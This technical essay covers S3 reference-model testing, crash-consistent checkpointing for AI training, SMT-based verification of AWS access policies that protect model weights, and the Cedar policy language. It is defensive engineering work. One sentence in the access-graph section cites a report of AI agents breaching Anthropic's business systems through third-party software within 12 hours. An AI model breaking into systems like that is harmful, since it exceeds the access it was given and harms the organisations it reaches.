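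AWS has since extended reference models from the storage node to the service that customers use. *High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services (Operational Systems)* (Jaber, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Java model of S3's public interface. It is meant to ensure that S3 keeps giving the same responses, including error messages, while hundreds of developers change the code. The model accepts every permitted response, because two correct versions of S3 may differ, for example in which of two errors they report first. An older version of S3 would therefore be a poor reference. The tool also records which error each version reports first, and then requires that version to be consistent.

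Jaber and colleagues replaced random inputs with a systematic list. For a simplified request to read a file, they ask six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bucket (S3's name for a container of files) exists and whether the file does. Six questions give 64 combinations of answers, but only 21 are possible, since a file can't exist in a missing bucket. The tool lists the 21 and, for each one, creates any buckets and files it needs and sends one request.

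The real request has 21 parameters and about 10²⁵ combinations, far too many to test. The tool assumes that S3 stops at the first error, so requests with three or more errors add nothing new. Even requests with no errors have about 10¹² combinations, and a three-hour test can run only about 432,000 requests. Engineers therefore choose groups of related parameters to test together, and use longer background runs to look for interactions between the groups.

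The tool has found 372 deviations from the model, 46 of them serious, in code that had already passed ordinary tests. It found 171 before the 2023 launch of S3 Express One Zone (a new implementation of S3 for faster storage), 92 during a rewrite of S3's front end, and 109 in regular releases.

Jaber and colleagues also compared their systematic method with random property-based testing. In one trial, 28,457 random requests covered only 9,040 distinct combinations. In another, random testing needed 3,200 requests on average to cover eight combinations, while their method needed eight. The comparison favours their tool because it counts combinations the tool defines, not bugs found, but it shows how much random testing repeats itself when engineers can list the cases that matter. Listing them is easier for single requests than for ShardStore, where bugs may depend on a long sequence of writes,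 crashes and reclamations. The new model runs one request at a time, and other checks cover concurrency.

Those other checks now include proofs, according to AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026). When engineers change the service that records where S3 keeps each customer's files, automated proofs check that the change preserves consistency. AWS does not describe the proofs or what they assume.

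## Making large checkpoints survive crashes

ShardStore handles many small writes from many customers, while a training job writes several terabytes at once from thousands of workers. Both need *crash consistency*, which means that storage is left in an allowed state whenever a crash happens. For a checkpoint, a restarted job must find either the whole new checkpoint or the whole previous one.

### What a job saves, and where

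*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the checkpoint system that ByteDance uses for its own models. The system saves the weights and the optimizer state, which includes running averages used to compute each weight's next update. It also saves the step number, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the job's position in the training data. Without that position, a restarted job would repeat or skip some data.

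The optimizer state makes a checkpoint much larger than the finished model. With Adam, a common optimizer, a job typically saves three 32-bit numbers for each parameter: a precise copy of the weight and two running averages. That is 12 bytes per parameter, compared with two in the finished model. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses the 12-byte figure, which gives about 4.9 terabytes for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The largest K2-Horizon model would need about 4.5 terabytes.

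In ByteCheckpoint, each worker first copies its shard from the GPU to host memory, the machine's ordinary memory. Training then continues while background processes convert the data into files and upload them to remote storage. Other systems write to a local disk first. A copy in host memory can survive a crash of the training process but not a power failure. A copy on a local disk survives a power failure but is unreachable if the machine breaks down, so only the remote copy protects against losing the machine.

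The upload is slow. A complete save took 200 seconds on average in earlier ByteDance jobs with a 175-billion-parameter model on 4,096 GPUs. *TierCheck* reduces the delay by saving only recent changes between full copies.

### How often to save

Meta's 2024 account of training Llama 3 is still the usual reference for failure rates. The job had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. Hardware caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

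Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. The storage industry association SNIA (2026) projects 50 to 60 failures a day for 100,000 GPUs. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a projection of one failure about every 14 minutes for 131,072 GPUs. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of that size would have one every 23 minutes, so these projections depend heavily on which cluster supplied the data.

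Let *c* be the time that training stops for each save, *t* the time between saves and *M* the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a share *c*/*t* of the job's time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys *t*/2 of work on average, and this happens once every *M*. The share of time lost is therefore about

L(t) = c/t + t/(2M)

The loss is smallest where the derivative, −c/t² + 1/(2M), is zero, which gives

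t = √(2cM)

If a save takes one minute and failures come every 3.1 hours (186 minutes), the best interval between saves is √372, or about 19 minutes. The table compares this case with three others and uses Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 seconds for a Llama 3 save.

| Time between failures | Training stops for | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 3.1 hours | 2.5 seconds | 4 minutes | 2% |
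| 0.23 hours | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 38% |
| 0.23 hours | 2.5 seconds | 64 seconds | 8% |

SNIA expects that a 100,000-GPU job will need to save a checkpoint every 30 to 40 seconds to spend 97.5% of its time on useful training. By this formula, that interval is best only if each save stops training for about 0.4 seconds.

The formula ignores restart time and is less accurate when failures are almost as frequent as saves. *SPARe* (2026) gives a version for jobs that lose most of their time to restarts. With a ten-minute restart, that version raises the interval to 21 minutes in the first row and 8 minutes in the third. Detecting a failure can also take ten minutes, which is about the default timeout in PyTorch. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that regular inspections cut this to 30 seconds for a crashed network card.

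Background uploads shorten the pause, but a failure during an upload sends the job back to the previous checkpoint. A job also can't keep saving checkpoints faster than it can upload them, so with 200-second uploads it can't sustain the 64-second interval in the last row.

### Thirty-two states on disk

Suppose four workers each write a shard and a coordinator writes the manifest. An operating system usually holds new data in memory, then sends it to disk in whatever order is fastest. A program can force a file to disk by calling `fsync`. If no program calls it, a power failure can leave any combination of the five files on disk.

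Each file is either there or missing, which gives 2⁵ = 32 states. The manifest exists in 16 of them, and in 15 of those at least one shard is missing. A restart from any of these 15 would choose the new checkpoint and then fail or load incomplete data.

Now suppose the coordinator waits until every worker has called `fsync` and reported success before it writes the manifest. While the manifest is missing, any of the 16 combinations of shards can occur. Once the manifest exists, all four shards exist too, which adds one state. None of these 17 states is bad, because the restart uses the previous checkpoint in the first 16 and the new one in the last. ShardStore's dependencies enforce the same kind of order.

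An engineer can generate these states without cutting the power. The test replaces the storage with a recorder, runs one save and keeps a log of the writes and `fsync` calls. It then builds every disk that a crash could have left:

```
for every point in the log:
    safe    = earlier writes that an fsync had forced to disk
    unsure  = all other earlier writes
    for every subset S of unsure:
        build a disk with the old checkpoint, safe and S
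        restart the job from that disk
        check that it loads all of the new checkpoint or all of the old one
```

Without `fsync`, the loop reaches 32 different disk states, and 15 of them fail the check. With the correct order, it reaches 17, and all of them pass.

A crash can also leave a file partly written. If each file may be missing, partial or whole, the unordered save has 3⁵ = 243 states and the ordered one has 83. In one of the 83, all four shards are whole but the manifest is partial. To prevent this, programs usually write the manifest under a temporary name, call `fsync` and then rename the file, which many file systems do in a single step.

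With ten thousand shards, even the ordered save has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. But all workers run the same code, so a test can often treat their shards as interchangeable and consider only how many are missing. In the example with whole files, this reduces the 17 states to six.

### Tools that search for crash bugs

In *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues presented ALICE, a tool that examines how a program updates its files and looks for places where it relies on behaviour that a file system may not provide. They found 60 such weaknesses in eleven widely used systems, including databases and version control software. They also tested six Linux file systems and found large differences in what survives a crash, so checkpoint code that is safe on one may be unsafe on another.

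*Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (2018) describes CrashMonkey, which tests the file system itself. The tool records disk writes, replays them up to a simulated crash, lets the file system recover, and compares the recovered files with a correct copy. A companion tool generates every sequence of file operations within set limits.

*Scalable and Accurate Application-Level Crash-Consistency Testing via Representative Testing* (Gu, Neal et al., 2025) reduces the number of states to test by grouping related operations, such as those in the same function, and testing one representative of each group. Its tool, Pathfinder, found 18 bugs in eight systems, seven of them new. In two hours of testing on large databases, it found four times as many bugs as ALICE. The grouping is a rule of thumb, so Pathfinder can miss a bug that affects only some members of a group.

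One of their examples closely resembles a checkpoint bug. The database RocksDB has a file that points to its latest manifest. To update it, RocksDB writes a new version under a temporary name, renames it and calls `fsync` on the directory, which holds the file names. A rare code path skipped the `fsync` call, so a crash could lose the updated pointer.

Crash tests of AI checkpoints have been less convincing. In *Crash-Consistent Checkpointing for AI Training on macOS/APFS*, Jeon (2025) interrupted 430 saves that did not use `fsync`, and none left a usable checkpoint. But every crash came before the program wrote its final commit record, so no save could have been complete. Jeon did not interrupt the safer methods. A separate test is more useful because it showed that checksums detected 1,199 of 1,200 deliberately damaged checkpoints.

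### Storage with a proof

A proof can cover every crash during every save, including those no test has recorded. Standard verification tools make this awkward because they describe what is true before and after a function runs, while a crash can happen in the middle. LeBlanc, Lorch and colleagues (2025) solved this in *PoWER Never Corrupts* by adding a condition to the write operation. Before each write, the programmer has to prove that the system could recover from every disk state the write might leave, including partial ones. The compiler removes the proofs, so they don't slow the program down.

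In the four-shard example, the shard writes would be easy to prove safe, because no manifest points to the new shards yet. LeBlanc and colleagues found that most of their proofs needed only this kind of argument about where a write goes. Proving the manifest write safe would require showing that all four shards are on disk. If the shards are on different machines, the proof would also have to cover the workers' reports to the coordinator.

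They used the method to build CapybaraKV, a key-value store for persistent memory, which keeps its contents when the power fails. CapybaraKV has 5,531 lines of executable code and 14,255 lines of specification and proof, or 2.6 lines for each line of code, compared with seven for the earlier verified store. A team that included newcomers to verification spent about a year and a half on the design, code and proofs. The tool checks all the proofs in under a minute. A second, much smaller system took about nine hours to implement and verify once its specification was ready.

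CapybaraKV is about as fast as similar unverified stores, but it handles small records in tens of gigabytes of memory and doesn't allow concurrent writes to the same region. It would therefore suit manifests better than shards. Its proof relies on 5,244 lines of unproved code and specifications. Verified storage is still worth testing. Jeon notes that CrashMonkey found bugs in FSCQ, a file system with a machine-checked proof of crash safety.

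*SquirrelFS* (2024) uses a check that takes less effort. It expresses a file system's ordering rules as Rust types, so code that breaks a rule does not compile. This can't catch errors unrelated to order, or mistakes in the rules. A checkpoint library could borrow the idea by requiring a receipt from every shard's `fsync` before it lets the coordinator publish a manifest.

### How current systems recognise a complete checkpoint

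PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.filesystem* mostly follows the ordered protocol. In version 2.7, each worker writes its shards and calls `fsync`. After all the workers finish, the coordinator writes the manifest under a temporary name, calls `fsync` and renames it. The code doesn't call `fsync` on the directory, the step that RocksDB sometimes skipped, so a crash soon after a save could lose the manifest on some file systems.

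A worse error can occur if a job saves into a directory that already holds a checkpoint. By default, version 2.7 prints a warning and continues. The workers then overwrite the old shards, but the coordinator doesn't delete the old manifest until the end. A crash before that deletion can leave the manifest pointing to a mixture of old and new shards, which may load without an error. The comments in the code assume an empty directory, and a job can avoid the problem by using a new directory for each save. The test loop above would find the error if it started with an old checkpoint in the same directory.

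Orbax, a checkpoint library for the JAX framework, lets users choose between renaming a finished checkpoint and adding a commit file. A commit file is useful on cloud storage that can't rename a directory in one step.

ByteCheckpoint uses a barrier, an operation that finishes only when every worker has reached it. At about 10,000 GPUs, the usual barrier stopped training for about 20 seconds per save. Wan and colleagues replaced it with one that gathers confirmations through a tree of workers while training continues. But a barrier's result reaches only processes that are still running. If they all crash, the restarted job has to determine from the files in storage whether the save was complete.

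*Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids copying the weights out of the GPUs. Network switches duplicate the combined corrections that workers exchange at each step and send them to separate machines without GPUs, which apply them to their own copy of the model. Each correction has to arrive exactly once, and a machine updates its part of the copy only when it has received everything for that step.

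To test this, they stopped training at every second step for 500 steps and restarted it from the copy. The loss matched that of an uninterrupted run. This is good evidence that the arithmetic is correct, but the test used only one of the separate machines. With several, one machine could fall behind another, and a restart could then combine parts from different steps. A small TLA+ model could check that case.

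Leto keeps the working weights in memory when the training process crashes but the hardware still works. Restarting on the same hardware was enough to recover from 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs. A crash during a weight update can leave some weights old and some new, so Leto updates the weights in small chunks and commits each chunk together with its recovery data. After a crash, each worker resumes from its last committed chunk.

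Nobody appears to have published a formal check of any of these checkpoint systems. Such a check would need the right definition of a complete checkpoint. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves each model layer only after that layer has changed enough, so its checkpoints deliberately combine layers from different steps. In tests, the loss after a restart differed from that of an uninterrupted run by at most 0.54%. An invariant requiring every shard to come from the same step would reject these checkpoints, so the manifest would have to list the correct step for each layer.

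### Errors that crash checks miss

Crash tests assume that the data was correct when the job saved it. But processors and memory sometimes produce wrong values without reporting an error, and a checksum computed from those values will still pass. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to such errors during Llama 3's training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini's.

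ByteDance's system looks for fivefold jumps in the loss or the size of the corrections, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. By the time a jump appears, the job may have saved several damaged checkpoints. If several workers hold copies of the same weights, comparing the copies before a save would reveal damage to one of them, but not a wrong correction that every worker had applied.

A job can also load intact files incorrectly when the number of workers changes. ByteDance counted 1,870 cases in six months in which pretraining resumed with a different arrangement of workers, and more than 30,000 in which a checkpoint moved to another training stage or to evaluation. The loading code is complicated because shards are not always rectangular blocks. If two workers share a table of three rows and two columns, each may hold one and a half rows, and a small position error would put numbers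 in the wrong place.

Wan and colleagues tested this code by checking that the loss kept falling as expected after the change. In two tests they also increased the amount of data per step, which changes the loss curve and could hide a small error. Property-based testing would be stricter. An engineer could give every number in a small model a unique value, save the model with one random number of workers, load it with another, and check that every value is in the right place.

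Crash tests also can't prevent an authorised user from deleting the wrong checkpoints, because the storage is correctly carrying out a valid request. An access policy can limit the damage, for example by letting the training job add checkpoints but not delete them. A second copy under a separate account would protect against mistakes by anyone who has permission to delete the first.

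## Proving who can read model weights

An access policy can stop a training job from deleting its own checkpoints and limit who can read them. At AWS, a policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain principals certain actions on certain resources. A statement may apply only under certain conditions, such as when a request comes from a particular network. Many principals are *roles*, sets of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily.

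As AWS (2025) explains in its documentation, the default is to refuse every request except those from an account's root user. For any other request to succeed, at least one allow statement must match it and no deny statement may match it. The order of the statements makes no difference. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the allow statements and D₁, D₂ and so on are the deny statements, a policy allows a request exactly when

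(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

Even a policy with only two statements can have effects its author didn't expect. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, gives the example of a university course policy that lets everyone read the course files but denies students the exam answers. A tester who tries one student and one teaching assistant gets the right result for both. But anyone outside the university can read the answers too, because the deny statement covers only students. It is also easy to mistake a restricted policy for a public one. AWS describes a policy that allows access to everybody but has a deny statement that excludes everyone outside one organization.

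Trying more requests doesn't solve the problem, because policies can contain *wildcards*, patterns such as `train-*`, which matches any name that starts with `train-`. About 10¹⁷ names consist of `train-` followed by up to twelve lowercase letters, and a program that tried a million a second would need about 3,100 years to cover them. Testing only the roles that exist today would miss any created later.

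### Comparing two policies

AWS built a tool called Zelkova that checks all possible requests at once by turning policies into formulas for an SMT solver. The variables represent the request's principal, action, resource and any details that the policy's conditions mention. A wildcard becomes a constraint on a string, and a range of network addresses becomes a comparison of bits.

Engineers write the requirement as a second policy, Q, which allows everything that would be acceptable. To compare a real policy P with Q, the solver searches for a request that P allows and Q refuses. P is no more permissive than Q exactly when the formula

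P ∧ ¬Q

has no solution. Because Q is in the same language as P, engineers who already write access policies don't have to learn a separate language for specifications.

Wildcards make this problem very hard in the worst case, but most real policies are simple. On a million randomly chosen questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. General-purpose solvers can still fail on questions that look easy. Two of them couldn't determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No string does, because the first `*` in the second pattern can absorb the extra `b`. AWS added a solver that specialises in such patterns. If no solver finishes in time, Zelkova returns "unknown", and a cautious security check then has to treat the policy as unsafe.

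### A bucket of weights

In a hypothetical example, a company keeps its weights in an S3 bucket. The bucket's policy has one statement, shown here in simplified notation:

```
allow   principal:  train-*
        action:     GetObject
        resource:   weights/*
        condition:  network = vpc-train
```

The company wants only the role `train-prod`, which runs the production training job, to read the weights. Let W mean that a request is to read a file in this bucket, *p* be the role that sends it, and *n* be the private network it comes from. The bucket policy P and the reference Q are then

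P = W ∧ (p begins with "train-") ∧ (n = "vpc-train")

Q = W ∧ (p = "train-prod") ∧ (n = "vpc-train")

They differ only in the condition on *p*, so P ∧ ¬Q simplifies to

W ∧ (p begins with "train-") ∧ (p ≠ "train-prod") ∧ (n = "vpc-train")

This formula has solutions. One is a request from `train-sandbox`, a role for machines that run untrusted code written by a model in training. The solver returns such a request as a *witness*, an example that proves the policy too permissive. It could equally return `train-x`, a role that nobody has created. An engineer who wants a real role can add the list of existing roles to the formula, but leaving it out gives the stronger check, because the result then also covers roles that someone creates later. (The 2018 version of Zelkova reported only how two policies compared. Backes and colleagues planned to add witnesses.)

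Replacing `train-*` with `train-prod` repairs the policy. If P′ is the repaired policy, P′ ∧ ¬Q requires *p* to both be and not be "train-prod". This formula has no solution, so the repaired bucket policy allows no role other than `train-prod` to read the weights.

The engineer should also run the check in the other direction, because a bucket policy that denies all access passes the first check. If Q ∧ ¬P′ also has no solution, the production job can still read its weights.

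A small change to a condition can also let in requests it was meant to block. AWS has a version of the equality test that applies only if the request includes the detail being tested. With that version, the network condition becomes "if the request comes from a private network, the network is `vpc-train`". A request from the public internet satisfies this condition because it doesn't come from a private network. A reviewer could easily miss this, but the solver would return such a request as a witness.

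The repair may not be enough, because a role can have its own policy. If the role and the bucket belong to the same account, AWS usually requires an allow statement in only one of the two policies. Suppose the policy attached to `train-sandbox` lets it read every bucket in the account, a permission we call I. AWS now allows any request that satisfies P′ ∨ I, and the solver again returns `train-sandbox` as a witness.

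A deny statement fixes this, since it overrides an allow in any policy. The company can deny every read of the weights that is not from `train-prod` on the right network:

D = W ∧ ¬((p = "train-prod") ∧ (n = "vpc-train"))

The full check is then whether W ∧ (P′ ∨ I) ∧ ¬D ∧ ¬Q has a solution. It has none, whatever I allows, because any read of the weights that D does not deny satisfies Q. In practice the company would write D as two statements, one for the role and one for the network. It would also have to include more than `GetObject` in W, because S3 has a separate action for reading an old version of a file. Otherwise the proof would not cover earlier copies of the weights.

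### From one question to a list of readers

Most AWS customers never write a reference policy. S3's Block Public Access feature supplies one for them and can reject a new bucket policy that would make the bucket public. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, 2024) explains that the check infers from the policy which accounts, networks and users the customer trusts, then looks for access by anyone else. *Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) reported that the feature analysed millions of policies every day.

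This check would not have caught the mistake in the weights policy. According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, a policy that limits access to one fixed network does not count as public. `train-sandbox` is on that network, so the original policy would pass.

IAM Access Analyzer, another AWS service built on Zelkova, lists who has access and leaves the customer to judge whether that access is appropriate. The customer first chooses a *zone of trust*, either one account or a whole organization. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the service runs Zelkova repeatedly with increasingly specific queries and reports each party outside the zone that a policy lets in. In the rare cases where it can't determine whether a statement grants access, it reports a possible problem.

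In 2018, Amazon's Zelkova received between a few million and tens of millions of queries a day. By 2026, according to Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty*, the production services of the company's automated reasoning group processed billions of queries a day. These totals include work other than access policies, and they measure use, not mistakes found.

For weights, the people inside the company matter as much as outsiders, and checking their access means combining several kinds of policy. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show why a tool can't analyse each policy separately and then combine the answers. Suppose the weights are in one account and the training job is in another. The bucket's policy grants access to the training account as a whole, and that account's policy for `train-prod` lets the role read the bucket. Taken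 alone, the bucket's policy does not match `train-prod`, because it lists only the account. AWS nevertheless allows the request, because an account can pass its permission on to its roles. If no deny statement applies, the correct rule for this case is

role's policy allows it ∧ (bucket allows the role ∨ bucket allows the account)

Barnett and colleagues built a model that follows the production engine's code closely and uses Zelkova for each individual policy. The model and the engine agreed on all of about 1,500 tests, which covered the combinations of policy types and outcomes. The tests also exposed two cases that AWS's public documentation had not fully described. One of Amazon's security tools uses the model to list every principal that can reach highly sensitive data, such as payment and health records. Listing every principal that can reach a set of model weights would need the same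 analysis.

AWS (2025) announced a similar service for customers in June 2025. Access Analyzer can list the users and roles inside an organization that have access to selected resources. At launch it covered S3 buckets and two kinds of database storage, and analysed them once a day, so a role could gain and lose access to the weights between two scans. It does not work for organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

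A check before each change would close that gap. AWS offers one that compares an edited policy with the current version and flags any new access. It uses the same formula as before, with the current version as the reference. This is probably the most useful check for a team that changes its policies often, because an engineer only has to review the differences.

Companies can also build such tools themselves. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a system for proving that Stedi's own staff can never read its customers' data. An AI company could try to prove something similar about its employees' access to model weights.

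Microsoft and Google have published less about proofs of this kind. Microsoft developed Z3, one of the solvers in Zelkova, and its researchers built SecGuru, which uses a solver to compare network rules. Google Cloud customers can list who has access to a resource and replay recent requests against a proposed policy, but replaying doesn't cover requests that nobody has made yet. *Model checking access control policies* (2023) applies a model checker to Google Cloud's access policies, but it is an academic case study rather than a Google product.

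### Reaching the weights indirectly

The checks so far cover a principal that reads the bucket directly. A principal without that permission may still be able to obtain it in several steps. Engineers can represent these steps as a graph, in which an arrow from X to Y means that whoever controls X can take control of Y or read it:

```
research-tool  ->  deploy       may assume this role
deploy         ->  train-prod   may start a machine with this role
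train-prod     ->  weights      may read the files
```

Each permission looks reasonable by itself, but together they give `research-tool` access to the weights in three steps. An SMT solver can determine whether each arrow exists, because assuming a role is a request like any other, and an ordinary graph search then finds the paths. AWS describes Access Analyzer's internal findings as access paths, but the examples in its documentation combine several policies on one request. A team would need to test whether the service follows chains of roles before relying on it to do so.

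A principal that can edit the bucket's policy also needs an arrow to the weights, even if it can't read them now, because it could grant itself permission. AWS warns that such a principal may also be able to turn off the bucket's public-access block, and recommends setting the block for the whole account.

Predicting exactly what people could do through a long series of policy changes is much harder. *On the Decidability of the Safety Problem for Access Control Policies* restates a classic result that, in a general model of access control, no program can answer this question in every case. The graph avoids this problem by treating anyone who can edit a policy as already having everything the policy could grant. The search always finishes if the list of roles and resources is fixed. It will report some paths that nobody could use, but it won't miss a path made of permissions in the graph.

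The search is also practical if it starts at the weights and works backwards. Barnett and colleagues report a median of 182 milliseconds per request. At that speed, asking one question about each of 70,000 principals would take about three and a half hours on a single machine, and each further role on a path would add another round of questions. The questions are independent, so they can be split across many machines.

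Other routes fit into the graph only partly:

| Route | What engineers can add | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption keys | A rule that a reader needs both the file and the key | Data that someone has already decrypted |
| Copies and caches | A separate entry for each known copy | Copies that nobody recorded |
| Machines with weights in memory | An arrow from everyone who may log in or run code there | Software flaws that let an intruder take over |
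| Third-party software | An arrow from the vendor's account | Who can act inside the vendor's systems |

Encryption makes the weights harder to read directly, since a stolen file is useless without permission to use the key. On AWS, the key's policy has to allow that use explicitly. But anyone who can edit the policy could grant themselves that permission, so the graph should also include permission to edit the policy.

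Copies of the weights are harder to account for. If `train-prod` can read the weights and write to a log bucket, the policies show that the logs could contain weights, but not whether they do. Adding an arrow for every such possibility would produce many false alarms, so engineers would need to track the data itself. Amazon Science mentions a tool called Peri that does this across all of Amazon's accounts, but doesn't explain how it works or how much it misses.

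The most serious gap concerns the machines that use the weights. Cloud policies govern requests to the cloud provider, but not what a program reads from its own machine's memory. An intruder who takes over a training machine can copy the weights from memory, or use the machine's credentials to request the files as `train-prod`. Those requests satisfy Q, so the proof remains correct even as the weights leave the bucket. Limiting where the intruder can send them requires controlling network paths.

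Access Analyzer can report that a software vendor's outside account has access, but it has no information about the users or policies inside that account. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a report that AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours.

### Trusting the system that enforces the policy

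A proof about a policy's text protects the weights only if AWS enforces the policy correctly. The authorization engine that enforces it handles more than a billion requests a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how AWS replaced this engine with a formally verified version.

The team first wrote a specification of the old engine's behaviour in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved 52 facts about it, including that a matching deny statement always overrides an allow. They then wrote an efficient engine in Dafny, proved that it meets the specification, and translated it into Java. The engine has 2,751 lines of Dafny, and the specification and proofs have 11,570. The project took four years. AWS deployed the new engine in 2024, and it is three times as fast as the old one.

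The proof depends on another 1,557 lines describing how Java's standard libraries behave, which the team assumed were correct. It also can't show that the specification describes the old engine accurately, so the team ran both engines on the same production requests and compared their answers. This exposed rare cases that the specification had left out. The team deployed eight versions for comparison before launch, and the last gave the same answers as the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, or about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second.

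This is strong evidence that the new engine behaves like the old one, but weaker evidence that the old behaviour was right, because the aim was to preserve it. The proof also doesn't cover whether each of the more than 200 AWS services sends the engine a correct description of every request. If a storage service reported the wrong role or network, the engine could apply the policy correctly and still release the weights.

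Users also have to trust the solver. Winterer and Su (2024) note that the developers of Z3 and cvc5, two leading solvers, have fixed hundreds of bugs found by automated testing. They also show a formula that exposed a critical error in cvc5's reasoning. If a solver wrongly reports a solution, an engineer can discover the mistake by evaluating the policy on the request it describes. It is more dangerous if the solver wrongly reports that no solution exists, because the engineer has no request to examine and the policy appears safe.

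Running several solvers doesn't protect against this error if the tool accepts the first answer, because a faulty solver may finish first. For a policy that protects weights, a company could reasonably wait until two different solvers agree, or require a proof that a separate program can check.

AWS spent much of the four years reconstructing the rules of an engine it had used for about a decade before attempting a proof. Its engineers later designed a policy language, Cedar, with proofs in mind from the start.

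## Cedar, an authorization language designed for proof

Cedar is a language for controlling permissions inside other applications, while AWS's own policies control requests to its cloud services. AWS released Cedar as open source in May 2023 (*Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control*, 2023). A company defines its own kinds of users, files and actions and writes rules about them in Cedar, and its program calls Cedar's engine before each sensitive operation. As with AWS's policies, a request succeeds only if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does.

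### What the language leaves out

A Cedar rule can't run a general loop, change data, call another service or read a clock. It can multiply a number only by a constant, and it can match text only against simple wildcard patterns. It can test whether someone belongs to a team, directly or through a nested team, but it can't search all teams for one with a given property. Cedar also has no null value.

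Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that these omissions make exact analysis possible. They compare Cedar with Rego, a popular policy language that allows much more general rules. A program can always determine whether two sets of Cedar rules give the same answers, but no program can do this for every pair of programs in Datalog, the logic language Rego is based on.

The restrictions also make decisions fast. In a test by Cedar's developers, using a document-sharing example with 50 users, a typical decision took 5 microseconds in Cedar and 676 in Rego. Rego would have been much faster if the application had computed the group memberships in advance.

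### A rule that requires a second person

Suppose a company wants only its release team to read model weights, and only with a second person's approval that has not expired. It could write two rules:

```
permit (
    principal in Team::"release",
    action == Action::"readWeights",
    resource in Store::"weights"
);

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"readWeights",
    resource in Store::"weights"
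)
unless {
    principal in Team::"release" &&
    context has approval &&
    context.approval.reader == principal &&
    context.approval.file == resource &&
    context.approval.approver != principal &&
    context.approval.approver in Team::"approvers" &&
    context.now < context.approval.expires
};
```

`&&` means "and", and `context` holds facts about the request that the application sends with it. The conditions are in the `forbid` rule so that they still apply if someone later adds another `permit` rule, such as one that lets administrators do anything.

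Removing the line `context has approval`, which looks redundant, would give the whole release team access to the weights. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. Ignoring a `permit` rule is safe because it can only reduce access, but ignoring a `forbid` rule can increase it. Without that line, a request with no approval would cause an error when Cedar looked up `context.approval.reader`. Cedar would then ignore the `forbid` rule, and the `permit` rule would let the request through.

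Cedar's *validator* catches this mistake before the rule goes live. It checks rules against a *schema*, in which the company declares its types of users, files and requests. If the schema lists the approval as optional, the validator rejects a rule that uses it without first checking that it exists. A rule that passes can still produce some errors, such as a sum too large for Cedar's integers.

Even a correct rule depends on what the application tells Cedar:

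| Requirement | What Cedar decides | What the application must get right |
|---|---|---|
| The reader is on the release team | Whether the user is in the team, directly or through another team | Who sent the request, and who is on the team now |
| A second person approved | Whether the approver is a different user and on the right team | That this user really approved this read, and that nobody has two accounts |
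| The approval is still valid | Whether the current time is before the expiry time | The current time |
| The rule covers the file | Whether the file is in the store | That every copy of the weights is listed there |

Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests, so these rules can't limit an approval to a single use. The application would have to mark approvals as used. It must also call Cedar before every read and enforce its decision. Anyone who can read the storage bucket directly bypasses Cedar, so the company would still need a bucket policy that grants access only to this application.

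### Proofs about a model, tests of the code

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team checks the engine by writing its core components twice, once as a short, readable model and once as fast production code in Rust. The team proves properties of the model. Because the model is also a program, they can also run it and the Rust code on the same inputs and compare the results, a method called differential testing. The ShardStore team used its reference models in much the same way, but without proving properties of them.

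Cedar's first model was in Dafny, which searches for much of a proof automatically. This worked well for short proofs about how rules combine. The Cedar (2023) project proposed switching to Lean because longer proofs about the validator had to be highly detailed to remain reliable, and Lean suited such proofs better. In Lean, an engineer writes the steps of a proof and a small program checks them. Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists several other checkers that also accept Cedar's proofs, so a mistake in Lean's own checker is unlikely to have let an invalid proof through.

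The team proved that a request is always refused if a `forbid` rule matches it, that nothing is allowed without a matching `permit` rule, and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. They also proved that the engine can skip rules irrelevant to a request without changing the decision. The hardest proof showed that a rule the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as checking whether a number is less than a name. That proof took 18 person-days, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*.

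| Component | Lines of model | Lines of proof | Lines of Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | none |
| Evaluator and authorizer (apply the rules) | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser (reads the text of the rules) | none | none | 4,114 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

Without the parser, the Rust code is about seven times as long as the model. The proofs are 3.4 times as long as the model, or about half as long as the Rust code.

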